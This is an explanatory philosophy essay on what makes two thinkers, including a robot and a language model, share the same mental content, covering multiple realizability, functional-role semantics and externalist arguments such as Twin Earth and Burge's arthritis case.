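# Multiple realizability, externalism and interpretivism on when two minds share the same content

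## What it takes for two systems to think the same thing

In the philosophy of mind, the *content* of a mental state is what the state is about or expresses. Someone who believes that water boils at 100 °C at sea level has a belief with that content. People ordinarily assume that many thinkers can share a content, and they sometimes include thinkers that are not human. A robot might have silicon circuits where a person has nerve cells, but be organised so that its internal states affect one another as the person's do. A language model is a program that has learned from an enormous body of text to predict which words come next, and it has no senses or thermometer. If asked at what temperature water boils at sea level, the person, the robot and the model would all answer 100 °C, and it is natural to credit all three with the same belief.

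Nothing physical matches across the person, the robot and the language model. The person has firing nerve cells, the robot has voltages, and the language model has long lists of numbers that chips in a data centre store and multiply. So if they do think the same thing, something other than their material must explain it, and philosophers have argued for more than fifty years about what that could be. The robot and the model raise different problems, because the robot may differ from the person in little besides its material. The model also differs in its organisation and in its contact with water, which it has encountered only as a word.

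### Questions that run together

Someone who asks whether the language model "really thinks" that water boils at 100 °C may be asking whether the model has states with content at all, what makes such a state about water rather than alcohol, or whether its content is the same as that of the asker's own belief. People often mistake an answer to one of these questions for an answer to another.

The representational status question, as Martínez (2025) calls it in *Mental Representation*, is whether something has content at all. Hardly anyone thinks that river pebbles represent anything, while many theorists accept that some activity in the brain's visual pathway does. Many cases between these two are disputed, including the alarm calls of vervet monkeys, the chemical signalling of bacteria, and language models. *Are language models rational?* (2024) gives a quick argument that language models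 have beliefs: they seem to know a lot about the world, and whoever knows something also believes it. But the paper also distinguishes two doubts. A model's internal states might not represent anything, or they might represent things without being beliefs, much as a person can picture water boiling at 50 °C without believing it.

The content question comes up once the status question has a positive answer. Rats and people have place cells, neurons that fire when the animal is at a particular spot, and many researchers believe that this activity represents places. The content question is what makes it represent places rather than something else. Chalmers (2025), in *Propositional Interpretability in Artificial Intelligence*, distinguishes semantics from metasemantics. It is semantics to state that "+" means addition, and metasemantics to explain that meaning by how a community uses the sign.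 The competing theories of content are metasemantic theories applied to mental states.

Theories of content are harder to construct than they look, because any serious one has to leave room for error. Martínez considers a toy theory, which nobody has ever held, that a representation's content is whatever causes it. Suppose a red wall and a white wall under a hidden red lamp both cause the same visual state. On this theory, the state's content is "red, or else white under a red lamp", which is true of both walls, so the state can never be mistaken. But a person who has misread a thermometer and believes that water boils at 90 °C at sea level is wrong about water, and reinterpreting the belief to make it true of something else would not help.

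Some philosophers, such as Shea in *Naturalising Representational Content*, work on status and content together. The question of whether two states have the same content gets less separate attention, perhaps because we can often answer it by finding the content of each state and comparing them. But we can sometimes tell that two states share a content without knowing what it is, just as we can lay two rods side by side and see that they are equally long without knowing how long either is. Two copies of one language model running the same input on neighbouring machines presumably have states with the same content, if they have any, even if an observer can't tell what that content is. Sameness also needs separate attention because a theory can assign a content to every state of every thinker and still imply that hardly any two thinkers share one, for instance if the content of each belief depends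 on everything else the thinker believes. Whether that implication refutes the theory is one of the main points of disagreement.

### The working vocabulary

A *vehicle* is the physical or computational state that carries a content. Egan, in *How to think about mental content*, describes it as a physical state or structure that has causal powers and produces behaviour. A sentence in ink and the same sentence spoken aloud are two vehicles with one content. In the running example, the vehicles are firing patterns, voltages and activation vectors (the lists of numbers a neural network computes as it processes an input). The term lets researchers refer to a candidate state before they have decided what content it carries, if any.

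The vehicle is not always easy to locate. A sleeping person still believes that water boils at 100 °C. Chalmers calls such standing beliefs dispositional and contrasts them with occurrent states, such as the judgment a person makes while watching a pot. He suggests that in a neural network, the weights (the numbers fixed by training) would encode the dispositional states and the activations would encode the occurrent ones. Comparing a sleeping person's belief with a model's activation vector therefore means comparing two different kinds of thing.

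A *propositional attitude* is a relation, such as believing or wanting, between a thinker and a proposition, which is something true or false. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Mental Representation* gives an example in which one person believes that Elvis is dead, another fears it, and a third regrets it. All three attitudes have the same content, so two systems can share content and still be in very different mental states. Chalmers points out that this difference can matter a lot for an AI system, since a system that believes a war has broken out is nothing like one that has a war as its goal.

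Philosophers also disagree about what propositions are, which affects how finely contents should be distinguished. One standard view is that a proposition is a structure built out of concepts, as a sentence is built out of words. Another is that it is the set of possible worlds, or complete ways things could be, in which it is true. If the robot has a Fahrenheit thermometer and believes that water boils at 212 °F, while the person believes that it boils at 100 °C, their beliefs are true in exactly the same possible worlds, so the possible-worlds view counts their contents as identical. If propositions are structures of concepts, the contents may well differ, because the robot's thought contains a concept of a Fahrenheit degree and the person's does not. Some disputes about whether two minds "share a thought" may only be disagreements about how finely to distinguish contents.

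*Types* are kinds of thing, and *tokens* are their particular instances. Liebesman's *Types and Tokens* illustrates this with a note to his daughter: "Remember: homework, homework, homework!" The note contains four word tokens but only two word types. Similarly, if the person and the robot both believe that water boils at 100 °C, there are two token beliefs, one in each head, of a single type. The question of what makes their thoughts the same is therefore about what makes the two tokens belong to the same type.

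Finally, one set of properties, A, *supervenes* on another, B, when, in the slogan of the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Supervenience* (2005), "there cannot be an A-difference without a B-difference". Bennett (2025), in *Supervenience*, explains this with a dollar bill. The printed shapes supervene on the arrangement of the ink, because the shapes cannot change unless the arrangement does. But being a genuine dollar does not supervene on the ink, because a perfect counterfeit has the same marks in the same places and differs only in who printed it and where.

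Much of the argument about content is over whether it depends only on what is inside the head or also on surroundings and history. Suppose two people are physical duplicates but grew up in different places. If content supervenes on what is inside the head, they cannot differ in what they believe. If it supervenes only on the wider base, they can. Supervenience usually runs in one direction. As Bennett notes, if the mental supervenes on the physical, physical duplicates must be mental duplicates, but mental duplicates may differ physically, which leaves room for a robot to share a person's beliefs. Supervenience alone also doesn't establish what depends on what. A circle's area supervenes on its radius and its radius on its area, but they cannot each determine the other. A true supervenience claim narrows down where the basis of content lies, but it doesn't explain why content depends on that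 basis.

### Why anyone needs sameness of content

Much ordinary practice assumes that people share content, which makes it hard to accept that everyone's thoughts are slightly different. A translator who renders a French sentence about boiling water into English aims at a sentence with the same content, and if no two speakers ever share contents, then no translation is strictly correct. Disagreement also requires shared content. If one cook says that the pot is boiling and another denies it, but the first cook uses "boiling" to mean the first small bubbles and the second uses it to mean a rolling boil, they have not contradicted each other.

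Changing one's mind is a less obvious case. A pupil is taught that water boils at 100 °C everywhere, then gives up this belief when she hears that it boils at lower temperatures on mountains. She has changed her mind only if she now rejects the same claim she used to accept. Block (1998), in *Holism*, objects that theories on which meaning shifts along with belief make it hard to understand how anyone could change their mind, rationally or otherwise.

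Psychology also relies on shared content. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Multiple Realizability* retells an example from the psychologist Zenon Pylyshyn. A pedestrian in the United States sees a car crash, runs to a phone, and dials 9 and then 1. The next digit will almost certainly be another 1, and anyone who knows the emergency number can predict this from what the pedestrian saw, knows and intends. A complete record of nerve firings and muscle contractions would not yield the generalisation behind this prediction, because people learn the number, notice the emergency and press the key in indefinitely many physically different ways. If the robot were at the phone, the same generalisation would predict the same digit, provided that the robot's states had the same contents as the pedestrian's, a condition that itself needs explaining.

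Researchers have begun to test generalisations of this sort on language models. Safety researchers define terms such as "deception" and "scheming" by a model's beliefs and intentions. According to *Beliefs and Behavior in Language Models* (2026), these terms describe a model's behaviour usefully only if people can predict its actions from beliefs they can elicit from it. The paper's results, from single-shot decision problems, suggest that attributing beliefs can be a useful abstraction. The paper concedes that a sceptic could accept all the results and still deny that the model believes anything. That seems right, because successful prediction is evidence that attributing beliefs is useful, and whether usefulness is enough for belief is in dispute.

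Some considerations count against widely shared contents. As the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Meaning Holism* reports, some philosophers want meanings tied closely to each thinker's own beliefs and inferences, because they think nothing coarser will explain what that thinker does. Some empirical researchers prefer to drop the yes-or-no question of whether contents are shared. *Concept Representations in Vector Space* (2026) instead examines how far different people's representations of a given concept converge. This may well be the better question for an experiment, but it still requires a theory, because similarity is always similarity in some respect, and one has to choose a respect that has to do with content.

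### The positions, and what multiple realizability leaves open

Functional-role semantics is the view that a state's content is fixed by its functional role, which is its pattern of causes and effects among inputs, other states and outputs. The state's role in inference matters most. On this view, two states share the same content when they play the same role, even if the systems they belong to are made of different materials.

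Externalism is the view that content depends partly on a system's environment, history or community. The best-known argument for it is Hilary Putnam's Twin Earth thought experiment. On this view, two systems share a content only if they are related in suitably similar ways to the world around them, so being internally identical may not be enough.

Interpretivism is the view that to have a state with a given content is to be correctly interpretable as having it. Its model case is radical interpretation, in which an interpreter works out what a stranger believes and what their words mean without knowing either in advance. On this view, states of two systems share a content when the best interpretation of each system assigns that content to its state.

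These accounts can be combined. Some theorists let a state's internal connections determine something like its sense and its external connections determine what it refers to. In Chalmers's theory, something like information from the environment mostly determines the content of perception, and inferential role mostly determines the content of thought. He reports that such mixtures are increasingly common. An interpretivist can also count both a system's inferences and its surroundings among what an interpretation has to fit. The disagreement is often about which factor takes priority when they conflict.

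*Multiple realizability*, the thesis that different physical types can realize one mental type, allows physically different systems to share a thought but doesn't explain when they do, although it is often discussed as if it did. *Multiple Realizability* (Polger 2024) gives memory as an example. Humans remember using the hippocampus, bees use quite different structures called mushroom bodies, and silicon chips might one day do the job. How common such cases are is disputed. But even someone who accepts the example needs a reason other than anatomy to class what the bee and the human do as memory, since their anatomy differs. Such a reason is easy to give for mousetraps, because anything that catches mice counts as one, but not for the belief that water boils at 100 °C. Multiple realizability removes the objection that the robot and the language model are made of the wrong stuff, but it leaves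 open whether either of them has the belief.

Something else has to set the standard of sameness, and functional role is only one candidate. Externalists and interpretivists can readily accept multiple realizability. Putnam introduced the thesis into the philosophy of mind to argue against identifying mental states with brain states. It helped make functionalism, the theory that mental states are functional states, popular, but Putnam later used it to argue against functionalism too. According to the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy, he argued that systems in different computational states can also share a mental state, so sharing one requires neither the same program nor the same chemistry.

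## Sameness as a shared functional role in different materials

Putnam's first candidate for the standard of sameness was functional role. *The nature of mental states* (Putnam, 1975), first published under another title in 1967, argues against the brain-state theory, which holds that every type of mental state is identical to some physical-chemical type of brain state, as water is identical to H2O. Its main example is pain, and the argument runs roughly as follows.

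1. If pain is a type of brain state, there is some physical-chemical state that a creature's brain is in when, and only when, the creature is in pain.
2. Mammals, reptiles and octopuses all feel pain, so their very different brains must all be capable of that state. No physically possible creature that is incapable of pain can have a brain in that state.
3. The brain-state theory covers every psychological state. It therefore fails if a mammal and an octopus share even one, such as hunger, that goes with different physical-chemical states in the two animals.
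4. It is overwhelmingly probable that they do share one.
5. So the brain-state theory is very probably false.

Putnam presented the claim about hunger as an empirical prediction about biology. He conceded that octopuses and mammals had evolved almost identical eyes from different kinds of cells, so evolution might conceivably have arrived at a single physical state for pain too. But he thought this very unlikely, and even less likely to be true of every psychological state. A defender of the theory could also declare "the mammal's state or the octopus's state" to be one physical state, but Putnam dismissed that as ad hoc.

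Putnam proposed instead that pain is a functional state of the whole organism. He described organisms by machine tables, which list the probability of each next state and each movement, given the organism's current internal state and sensory inputs. For example, an organism in state 13 that receives input 7 might have a high probability of producing output 32 and going into state 3. State 13 could consist of nerve cells or circuits, because the table doesn't specify the material. Putnam suggested that an organism can feel pain only if its table includes something like preferences and a capacity to learn from experience, and it has sensors that normally signal damage to its body. He added a condition to prevent a swarm of bees from counting as a single creature in pain.

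Lewis thought that pain could be a brain state even if octopuses feel pain without sharing our brain states. According to the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy, he compared this to a lottery, where the only winning number can be 03 one week and 61 another. Similarly, pain could be one physical state in humans and another in molluscs. This is a good defence of the identity theory, but it doesn't explain what makes both states pain. Lewis's answer was that they play the same role.

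### Laws that hold across materials

Fodor (1974), in *Special Sciences*, extended the argument from mental states to the laws of psychology, economics and every other science apart from basic physics. Suppose that psychology has a law that anything in state S₁ goes into state S₂. On the classical account, reducing this law to physics takes three more laws:

- S₁ ↔ P₁ (a bridge law: something is in S₁ exactly when it is in physical state P₁)
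- S₂ ↔ P₂ (another bridge law)
- P₁ → P₂ (a law of physics)

Fodor thought the bridge laws were usually missing. His example was Gresham's law, the economic principle that bad money drives out good. Some monetary exchanges involve strings of wampum, others dollar bills, and others signing a cheque. A physical description of them all would be a very long list joined by "or", and a bridge law would have to cover every possible monetary system as well as the actual ones. Fodor saw no chance that such a list would correspond to a kind that physics has laws about.

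Fodor held a view he called token physicalism, on which every particular monetary exchange is a physical event. But he denied that the type "monetary exchange" matches any physical type.

Fodor also gave a reason, which Putnam had not, for not treating a list as a kind. Joining two kinds with "or" does not generally produce a third kind. For example, it is a law that sunlight on green plants causes carbohydrate synthesis, and a law that friction causes heat. But it is not a law that either sunlight on green plants or friction causes either carbohydrate synthesis or heat, even though that statement is true.

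Fodor's picture also explains why psychological laws have exceptions. Someone who believes that the water is boiling and wants to cook an egg will normally put the egg in, but sometimes the physical state that realizes this belief and desire won't lead to any state that realizes the action, perhaps because of a cramp. Physics can explain the failure without any exception to physical laws.

As with the emergency call, the law about the egg applies to the robot only if the robot has the same belief and desire as the person. Fodor assumes in his argument that a firing pattern and a voltage can both be instances of the same belief.

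### Defining a state by its role

Functionalists who want to explain this need to specify the role of a belief without mentioning its material. They also have to avoid using the word "belief", or the definition will be circular. The usual method comes from Frank Ramsey's work on scientific theories, which Lewis adapted to the mind. Consider a tiny theory of tea-making:

- Steam in front of a system causes it to believe that the kettle is boiling.
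- Going without a drink causes it to want tea.
- The belief and the desire together cause it to reach for the kettle.

We then replace each mental term with a variable and say that something fits:

- There are states x and y such that steam in front of the system causes x, going without a drink causes y, and x and y together cause it to reach for the kettle.

If T(x, y) abbreviates everything after "such that", the claim is ∃x∃y T(x, y). A system believes that the kettle is boiling if it has states x and y that satisfy T and is currently in x. The definition relates the belief and the desire to each other without using either word or mentioning neurons or silicon. A vending machine with a steam sensor, a timer and a mechanical arm would satisfy this toy theory, so a serious theory would need many more clauses. Some philosophers suspect that any object would satisfy even that theory under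 some way of dividing the object into states.

The Internet Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Mind and Multiple Realizability* explains two ways to read such a definition. For functionalists, the mental state is the state of having something that plays the role, and the person and the robot can literally share that state. For Lewis and David Armstrong, the word for the mental state refers to whatever physical state plays the role, so the person's belief is a firing pattern, the robot's is a voltage, and only the description is common to both. The difference matters for the metaphysics of mind but matters little here, because on both readings the shared role is the reason for classing the two together.

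The definition still refers to the steam and the kettle, however. The Ramsey-Lewis method leaves out what the inner states are made of, but someone has to choose how to describe the inputs and outputs. If the output is described as reaching with an arm, a system without arms can't have the belief, but many more systems can if the output is described as anything that gets tea made.

### From pain to "and"

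Pain was the standard example in this debate, but an account of pain does not automatically extend to content. A functionalist could hold that a state's role makes it a belief rather than a desire, but that something else makes it a belief about water. Block (1997), in *Semantics, Conceptual Role*, distinguishes this position from the stronger claim that the state's specific content also depends on its role. This is functional-role semantics, which Block calls conceptual role semantics.

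The functional role that matters for content includes only some of a state's causes and effects, namely those involved in reasoning, in decisions, and in getting from perception to action. Block (1986), in *Advertisement for a Semantics for Psychology*, compares it to the culinary role of herring, which includes only the effects of herring that bear on human dining. A happy thought might strengthen someone's immune system, but that effect is not part of what the thought means.

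Block illustrates this with a symbol that means "if ... then". Suppose a system has stored "if Felix is a cat, then Felix is an animal". Adding "Felix is a cat" makes it tend to store "Felix is an animal", and adding "Felix is not an animal" makes it tend to store "Felix is not a cat". When the question arises whether Felix is an animal, the system tends to look for "Felix is a cat". Although this description leaves out the symbol's meaning, it is hard to see what the symbol could mean other than "if ... then".

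The word "and" is an even easier case. A device could store sentences by closing relays, where closing a relay amounts to accepting a sentence. When it has accepted both P and Q, it closes the relay for a third sentence, C. When it has accepted C, it closes the relays for P and Q. These transitions determine what C means, provided that they never lead from truth to falsehood. C must then be true when P and Q are both true, because together they lead to C, and false when either is false, because C leads to each of them. Only the truth table for "and" meets both conditions. If a group of neurons had the same pattern of transitions among its sentences, it would also have a state that meant "and". Functional-role semantics is most convincing in cases like this, because the explanation doesn't seem to need any facts about relays or neurons.

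But the example assumes that a closed relay amounts to acceptance. If it amounted to rejection, the same wiring would reject C exactly when it rejected both P and Q, and C would mean "or". The transitions among sentences therefore can't determine by themselves whether C means "and" or "or". Something in the wider role, presumably the way accepted sentences guide action, has to distinguish acceptance from rejection.

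### The trouble with "water"

The relevant inferences for "and" fit on one line, but a list for "water" has no obvious end. People infer from "this is water" that it is liquid at room temperature, will put out a fire, is drinkable, contains hydrogen, and will boil at 100 °C at sea level. A small child makes only some of these inferences, and a chemist makes thousands more. If their thoughts about water have the same content, most of the inferences can't be essential to that content.

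Block says "the crucial question" for the theory is what counts as sameness of role. He imagines one person who would infer "dangerous" from "tiger" and another who wouldn't. It would be odd if this alone made them mean different things by "tiger". It is less clear whether they would mean the same thing if they disagreed about whether tigers are animals.

Block points out that counting only the inferences that hold by definition leaves too little to tell meanings apart. The inferences that look definitional for "cat", such as the one to "animal", are just as available for "dog", so the two words would have the same meaning. "Water" would have the same problem, because "liquid" and "substance" are also true of alcohol. Many philosophers, following W. V. Quine, also doubt that there is any principled line between inferences that hold by definition and those that depend on facts about the world.

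Hartry Field's version of the theory avoids the choice by counting everything. He measured role by conditional probability, how probable a thinker takes one sentence to be given another. Two sentences have the same role if and only if they have the same conditional probability relative to every other sentence. This definition is precise but far removed from what people do. Block reports Gilbert Harman's calculation that a thinker who reasoned this way from thirty pieces of evidence would have to keep track of about a billion probabilities (roughly 2³⁰, the number of ways of combining thirty things). The definition is also extremely demanding as a test of whether two people share a role, because they would have to agree on every one of those probabilities. Counting everything leads to holism about content, the claim that the content of each state depends on all or very many of the thinker's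 other states.

Christopher Peacocke and Paul Horwich propose something in between. Peacocke counts the inferences that a thinker finds compelling without needing a further reason, and Horwich counts the regularities of use that explain all the others. Peacocke's proposal suits "and" well, since nobody needs an argument to get from "P and Q" to P. It is much harder to name an inference about water that everyone with the concept finds compelling in this way. Horwich's proposal might do better, but someone would have to show which regularities explain the rest of a person's use of "water" and that other people's use has the same explanation.

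Block does not claim to have solved this. He calls himself "far from a true believer" and describes the theory as more of a framework. His version also adds a second factor to internal role, which connects "water" with the stuff in rivers and kettles. So two systems in which "water" has exactly the same internal role might still differ in some of their content.

### Are there really many realizers?

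Even if a theorist can say which role goes with which content, it remains open whether physically different systems ever play the same role, and whether it matters much if they do. Critics have raised doubts about both.

In 1992 Jaegwon Kim used Fodor's point about lists to argue against him. Kim's example was jade, which is two minerals, jadeite and nephrite, that look similar but differ chemically. If a thousand green pieces of jade all turned out to be jadeite, they would be no evidence that nephrite is green, so they wouldn't support the generalisation that jade is green. Jade is a bad kind for science to generalise about because it is just a list of two things. Kim argued that a multiply realized mental state is in the same position. If its realizers are physically similar enough to support shared laws, a physical science can cover them, and if they aren't, the mental kind has no laws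 of its own. Kim concluded that psychology should split into local theories, one for each kind of physical structure, and reduce to physical science piece by piece. Millikan (2021), in *Historical Kinds and the "Special Sciences"*, similarly holds that if psychological terms name multiply realized functional properties, human, ape, Martian and robot psychology must be different sciences.

Fodor replied that science is full of regularities that hold across physically different mechanisms, and that we shouldn't deny them just because we can't explain why they exist. He admitted that he couldn't explain it either. Loewer (2009) took the title of his paper from one of Fodor's questions, "why is there anything except physics?" Kim's comparison of functional kinds with jade also seems weaker than his argument needs. Jadeite and nephrite don't have to share anything beyond their looks, whereas states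 that play the same role must have the same relevant causes and effects.

The weakness of this answer is that we learn little from laws that follow from the role. If a state's role is to combine with a desire for eggs to cause egg-boiling, it is hardly a discovery that systems with that state tend to boil eggs. It would be a discovery to find out how quickly people forget a boiling point they have read once, because the role doesn't imply it, and there is no reason to expect the robot to forget at the same speed. Kim may well be right about laws of this second kind. But people who attribute a shared belief mostly want to predict what someone will infer and do, and the laws that follow from the role are useful enough for that.

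William Bechtel and Jennifer Mundale raised a different doubt in 1999, arguing that mental states look multiply realized only because philosophers describe minds coarsely and brains finely. Cao (2022), in *Multiple realizability and the spirit of functionalism*, summarises their point using pain. "Pain" is a very rough description, and an equally rough description of brains would find as much in common between a human's and an octopus's. A detailed description would bring out many differences between the brains, but also between human pain and octopus pain. At neither level would we find one mental type with two physical types. Many neuroscience experiments assume that neural mechanisms are continuous across species, which lends this argument some support. But Fiore (2007) observes in *Under the Spell of Multiple Realizability*, a master's thesis that defends reductionism, that no two human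 brains are identical at a fine enough grain, so writers on both sides have been able to cite the neuroscience.

This objection is strong against Putnam's octopus example, and it makes his "overwhelmingly probable" much less convincing. It is weaker against the robot. We could describe a brain so coarsely that the description also fitted a set of silicon circuits, but that description would leave out cells and chemistry and cover only what the parts do. It would then be a functional description, which is the kind functionalists already use.

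In *On Multiple Realization*, a post on the Blog of the APA summarising their 2016 book, Thomas Polger and Lawrence Shapiro complain that philosophers accepted multiple realization for decades without saying what it would take. A digital watch and an analogue watch are different realizations of a watch because they keep time by different mechanisms. Two analogue watches whose minute hands differ slightly in length are not, because the difference is irrelevant to how they keep time. An hourglass isn't a realization of a watch because it isn't enough like one. Polger and Shapiro turn these examples into four conditions. Two things realize a kind in different ways if one system of classification groups them together, another separates them, the features that separate them are among those that group them together, and they differ by more than the ordinary variation within the shared kind.

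These conditions exclude many familiar examples from brain plasticity, artificial intelligence and convergent evolution. If a brain recovers from damage by moving a function to different tissue, the new tissue may do the job in the same way as the old, in which case the difference is more like a longer minute hand than a digital mechanism. Polger and Shapiro conclude that some psychological kinds are identical to neural kinds and others may be multiply realized. Kenneth Aizawa and Carl Gillett, however, have argued that compensating differences are enough for multiple realization, as when one component is weaker in one system and another component makes up for it.

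Two people can fail these conditions and still share content. If their brains do the same thing in the same way, with only irrelevant differences, they don't count as multiple realizations, but they can still share a belief. The conditions matter for the robot, which would meet them if its circuits stored facts and drew conclusions by a relevantly different mechanism and the result was still belief. We need a theory of content to determine whether the result is still belief.

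Rosa Cao's own objection is that philosophers have underestimated what it takes to fill a functional role. Zenon Pylyshyn imagined replacing someone's brain cells one at a time with chips that kept the same inputs and outputs, and he expected the person to go on talking as before. Cao draws on forty years of neuroscience to argue that neurons do much more than pass on electrical pulses. They respond to chemicals that diffuse through the surrounding tissue, including nitric oxide. ATP, the molecule that supplies cells with energy, also serves as a signal. Neighbouring cells called astrocytes help to regulate the connections between neurons, and a neuron keeps altering its own future responses. A chip that did all of this at the right speed would have to be physically very like a cell. Simulating the chemistry on a computer may not be feasible, because it takes so much computation to simulate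 two proteins interacting for even less than a millisecond.

Cao also argues that giving the same answer doesn't show that the same process produced it. The person, the robot and the language model in the boiling-water example all answer 100 °C, and this counts as the same answer whether it is spoken or displayed on a screen. But that shows only that the output can take many forms, which is possible because we are there to translate between them.

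Critics of this argument can reply that it makes the role too detailed. William Lycan remarked that "neuron" can be as much a functional description as "pain", so functionalists who keep adding detail will eventually define mental states so that only biological brains can have them. Mazviita Chirimuuta accepts that living cells are crucial to the nervous system but looks for patterns at an intermediate scale, which persist through changes in the cells as a tornado's spiral persists through changes in the air. Cao doubts that multiply realizable patterns of this kind exist, but agrees that they would be worth having. She also limits her claim to the whole collection of states and processes that make up an ordinary mental life. She is agnostic or even optimistic about very specific capacities in restricted conditions, since far fewer functional properties matter there.

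### How fine the role must be

Whether speed matters to sameness of function depends on the level of detail. Cao counts speed as part of function because behaviour has to happen at the right time. Block thinks that if one person takes longer than another to reason from x to y, we needn't conclude that they mean different things by x or y. They can both be right, because the robot would have to match a brain's speed to duplicate everything the brain does, but someone who works out very slowly that the pot must be at about 100 °C may have exactly the same belief as a quick thinker. So even if Cao's argument succeeds completely, it rules out a silicon duplicate of a human mind but leaves open whether the robot can share this belief.

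Putnam's machine tables distinguish states much too finely to account for shared content. A state's identity depends on its place in the whole table, so two people whose tables differ anywhere strictly speaking share no states, and any difference in what they have learned might make their tables differ. But a very coarse role is too easy to fill. If the only requirement is a state that leads to saying "100 °C" when someone asks about boiling water, a talking doll with one recorded sentence and a suitable trigger would meet it.

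One response, which Block suggests, is to replace the dichotomy between same and different content with degrees of similarity along many dimensions, as decision theorists replace believing and not believing with degrees of belief. The child's "water" and the chemist's would then be similar in many respects and different in others. This fits the facts about people well, but a theorist would still need to choose the dimensions and decide how much each one counts, which amounts to deciding which inferences are relevant. Block also says that he would settle for a theory of human meaning alone. That would make the dimensions easier to choose, but we could no longer use the theory to determine whether the robot shares the person's belief.

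Even among people, it isn't clear which parts of the role matter. Fodor pointed out that Helen Keller, who was blind and deaf from early childhood, could think that water tastes great, and so can someone who sees and hears. If the role of "water" includes how water looks and sounds, their concepts have different roles, and it is hard to see how they share the thought. If the role excludes sight and sound, the theorist needs a reason that doesn't assume Keller and the other person mean the same thing. Fodor's explanation was that both concepts are suitably connected to the same stuff, and Block, despite defending functional roles, agreed that this was probably the main part of the explanation.

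## Externalism: sameness through a shared environment and history

If Keller and a sighted person share thoughts about water because both have dealings with the same stuff, then two people who have dealings with different stuff might fail to share a thought, however alike they are inside. Putnam argued for this in *The Meaning of "Meaning"* (1975). He was attacking two assumptions which, he thought, the traditional theory of meaning took for granted. One was that knowing what a word means is just a matter of being in a certain psychological state, which a person could be in whatever else existed. The other was that a word's meaning determines its *extension*, the set of things the word is true of. If both assumptions hold, two people in exactly the same psychological state must use a word for the same things. Putnam described a pair who don't:

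1. Twin Earth is a planet almost exactly like Earth, where people even speak English. But the liquid in its seas and taps, which they call "water", isn't H2O. It has a long chemical formula that Putnam shortens to XYZ, and at normal temperatures and pressures nobody can tell it from water.
2. In 1750 nobody on either planet knows the chemistry. Oscar₁ on Earth and Oscar₂ on Twin Earth can be exact duplicates in appearance, feelings, thoughts and inner monologue.
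3. Oscar₁'s word "water" is true of H2O, and Oscar₂'s is true of XYZ.
4. So the two men are in the same psychological state, but their words have different extensions.

Most doubts are about step 3. Oscar₁ would have called a glass of XYZ "water", which suggests that his word was true of it. Putnam answers that someone who teaches the word by pointing at a glass is using it for whatever is the same liquid as most of the stuff that speakers have been calling "water". Finding out whether two samples are the same liquid can take a lot of research, and people in 1750 could get it wrong, so Oscar₁ would have been mistaken about the glass. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Narrow Mental Content* adds that this depends on which liquids Earth contains. If some of our rivers had held H2O and others XYZ, "water" would have been true of both liquids, and the two men's words could have had the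 same extension.

Putnam's argument was about words, but Colin McGinn and Tyler Burge pointed out that it extends to beliefs. Suppose that XYZ boils at 97 °C at sea level, and that both Oscars have heard "water boils at 100 °C at sea level" and never checked. Oscar₁ has a true belief about H₂O and Oscar₂ has a false belief about XYZ, although nothing inside them differs.

The example is flawed because human bodies are mostly water, so Oscar₂ can't be a molecule-for-molecule duplicate. Putnam's other examples avoid this problem. He admitted that he couldn't tell an elm from a beech and that his concepts of the two trees were exactly the same. But his word "elm" was still true only of elms, because he could rely on other speakers who knew the difference. He called this the division of linguistic labour, and compared such words to a steamship, which takes a crew to operate.

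Putnam's conclusion that meanings "just ain't in the head" is a little misleading, because a belief can be in someone's head even if it counts as a belief about water only because of what is outside. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Externalism About the Mind* explains this with an example from Donald Davidson. A patch of red skin is sunburn only if the sun caused it, but the sunburn is still on the skin. Notre Dame Philosophical Reviews' *Foundations of Mind*, a review of Burge's essays, makes the same correction.

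### Arthritis in the thigh

Burge (1979), in *Individualism and the mental*, kept the physical surroundings the same and changed the community. His example begins with a man who has many ordinary beliefs about arthritis. He thinks that he has had it for years, that it hurts more in his wrists than in his ankles, and that it is better than cancer of the liver. He also tells his doctor that he thinks it has spread to his thigh. The doctor replies that arthritis is by definition an inflammation of the joints. The man is surprised but accepts this and asks what might be wrong with his thigh.

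Burge then imagines the same man in a different community. From birth until he speaks to the doctor, he has the same body, diseases, sensations and behaviour, and he picks up the word "arthritis" in the same casual way. But in this community, doctors, dictionaries and informed laypeople also use "arthritis" for various rheumatoid ailments outside the joints.

In the imagined case, the word "arthritis" doesn't mean arthritis, the man has no other word that does, and it is hard to see how he could have picked up the notion. So he doesn't believe that he has arthritis in his thigh. He believes that he has some broader ailment there, and he may be right. In the actual case, his belief is about arthritis and is false. The two beliefs differ in content, and the only relevant difference between the two cases is how other people use the word.

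Burge's argument applies to far more words than Putnam's argument about water, which requires a kind with a hidden nature. Burge gave similar examples about sofas and contracts, and the argument probably works for any word that a speaker can partly understand.

Tim Crane and Gabriel Segal object that the man never had the concept of arthritis. They think he has the same concept in both situations because he has the same dispositions in both. In their view, this concept applies to thighs as well as joints, and he mistakenly expresses it with the word "arthritis". But this makes the conversation with the doctor hard to explain. If the man's belief was about this broader condition, the doctor's reply didn't contradict it, and the man had no reason to give it up. Yet he behaves like someone who has learned that he was wrong about arthritis. This seems a good reason to prefer Burge's description,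 but it concerns how we describe people, and Crane and Segal could reply that psychology doesn't have to describe them that way.

Some experimental philosophers distrust such arguments altogether, because they think intuitions about these cases vary between cultures. Gertler (2012), in *Understanding the Internalism-Externalism Debate*, cites a 2009 survey in which a bare majority of philosophers called themselves externalists.

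### Names passed from speaker to speaker

Saul Kripke reached a similar conclusion about names in lectures published in 1972. Someone who has only heard that Richard Feynman was a famous physicist can still use the name "Feynman" to refer to him, even though that description fits many other people. On Kripke's account, this works because a chain of speakers links that person to Feynman. His parents named him, and the name passed from speaker to speaker until it reached someone who knew almost nothing about him. Each speaker must intend to use the name for the same person as the speaker they learned it from. Someone who hears the name "Napoleon" and gives it to a pet aardvark doesn't meet this condition, and so starts a new chain.

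The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Externalism About Mental Content* reports that Kripke applied this to words for natural kinds as well as to names. A child and a chemist can both talk about water because their uses of the word go back to the same liquid. They don't need to share any particular inference, so the theorist doesn't have to find the inferences that everyone who thinks about water must make. Finding them was the main difficulty for functional-role semantics, and I think avoiding it is externalism's biggest advantage as an account of shared content.

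The cases also show that neither a shared substrate nor a shared internal role is sufficient for shared content. The man with the sore thigh has the same brain and the same internal pattern of inferences in both situations, but the contents of his beliefs differ. A shared substrate isn't necessary either, unless for some reason only nerve cells could have the right relations to water.

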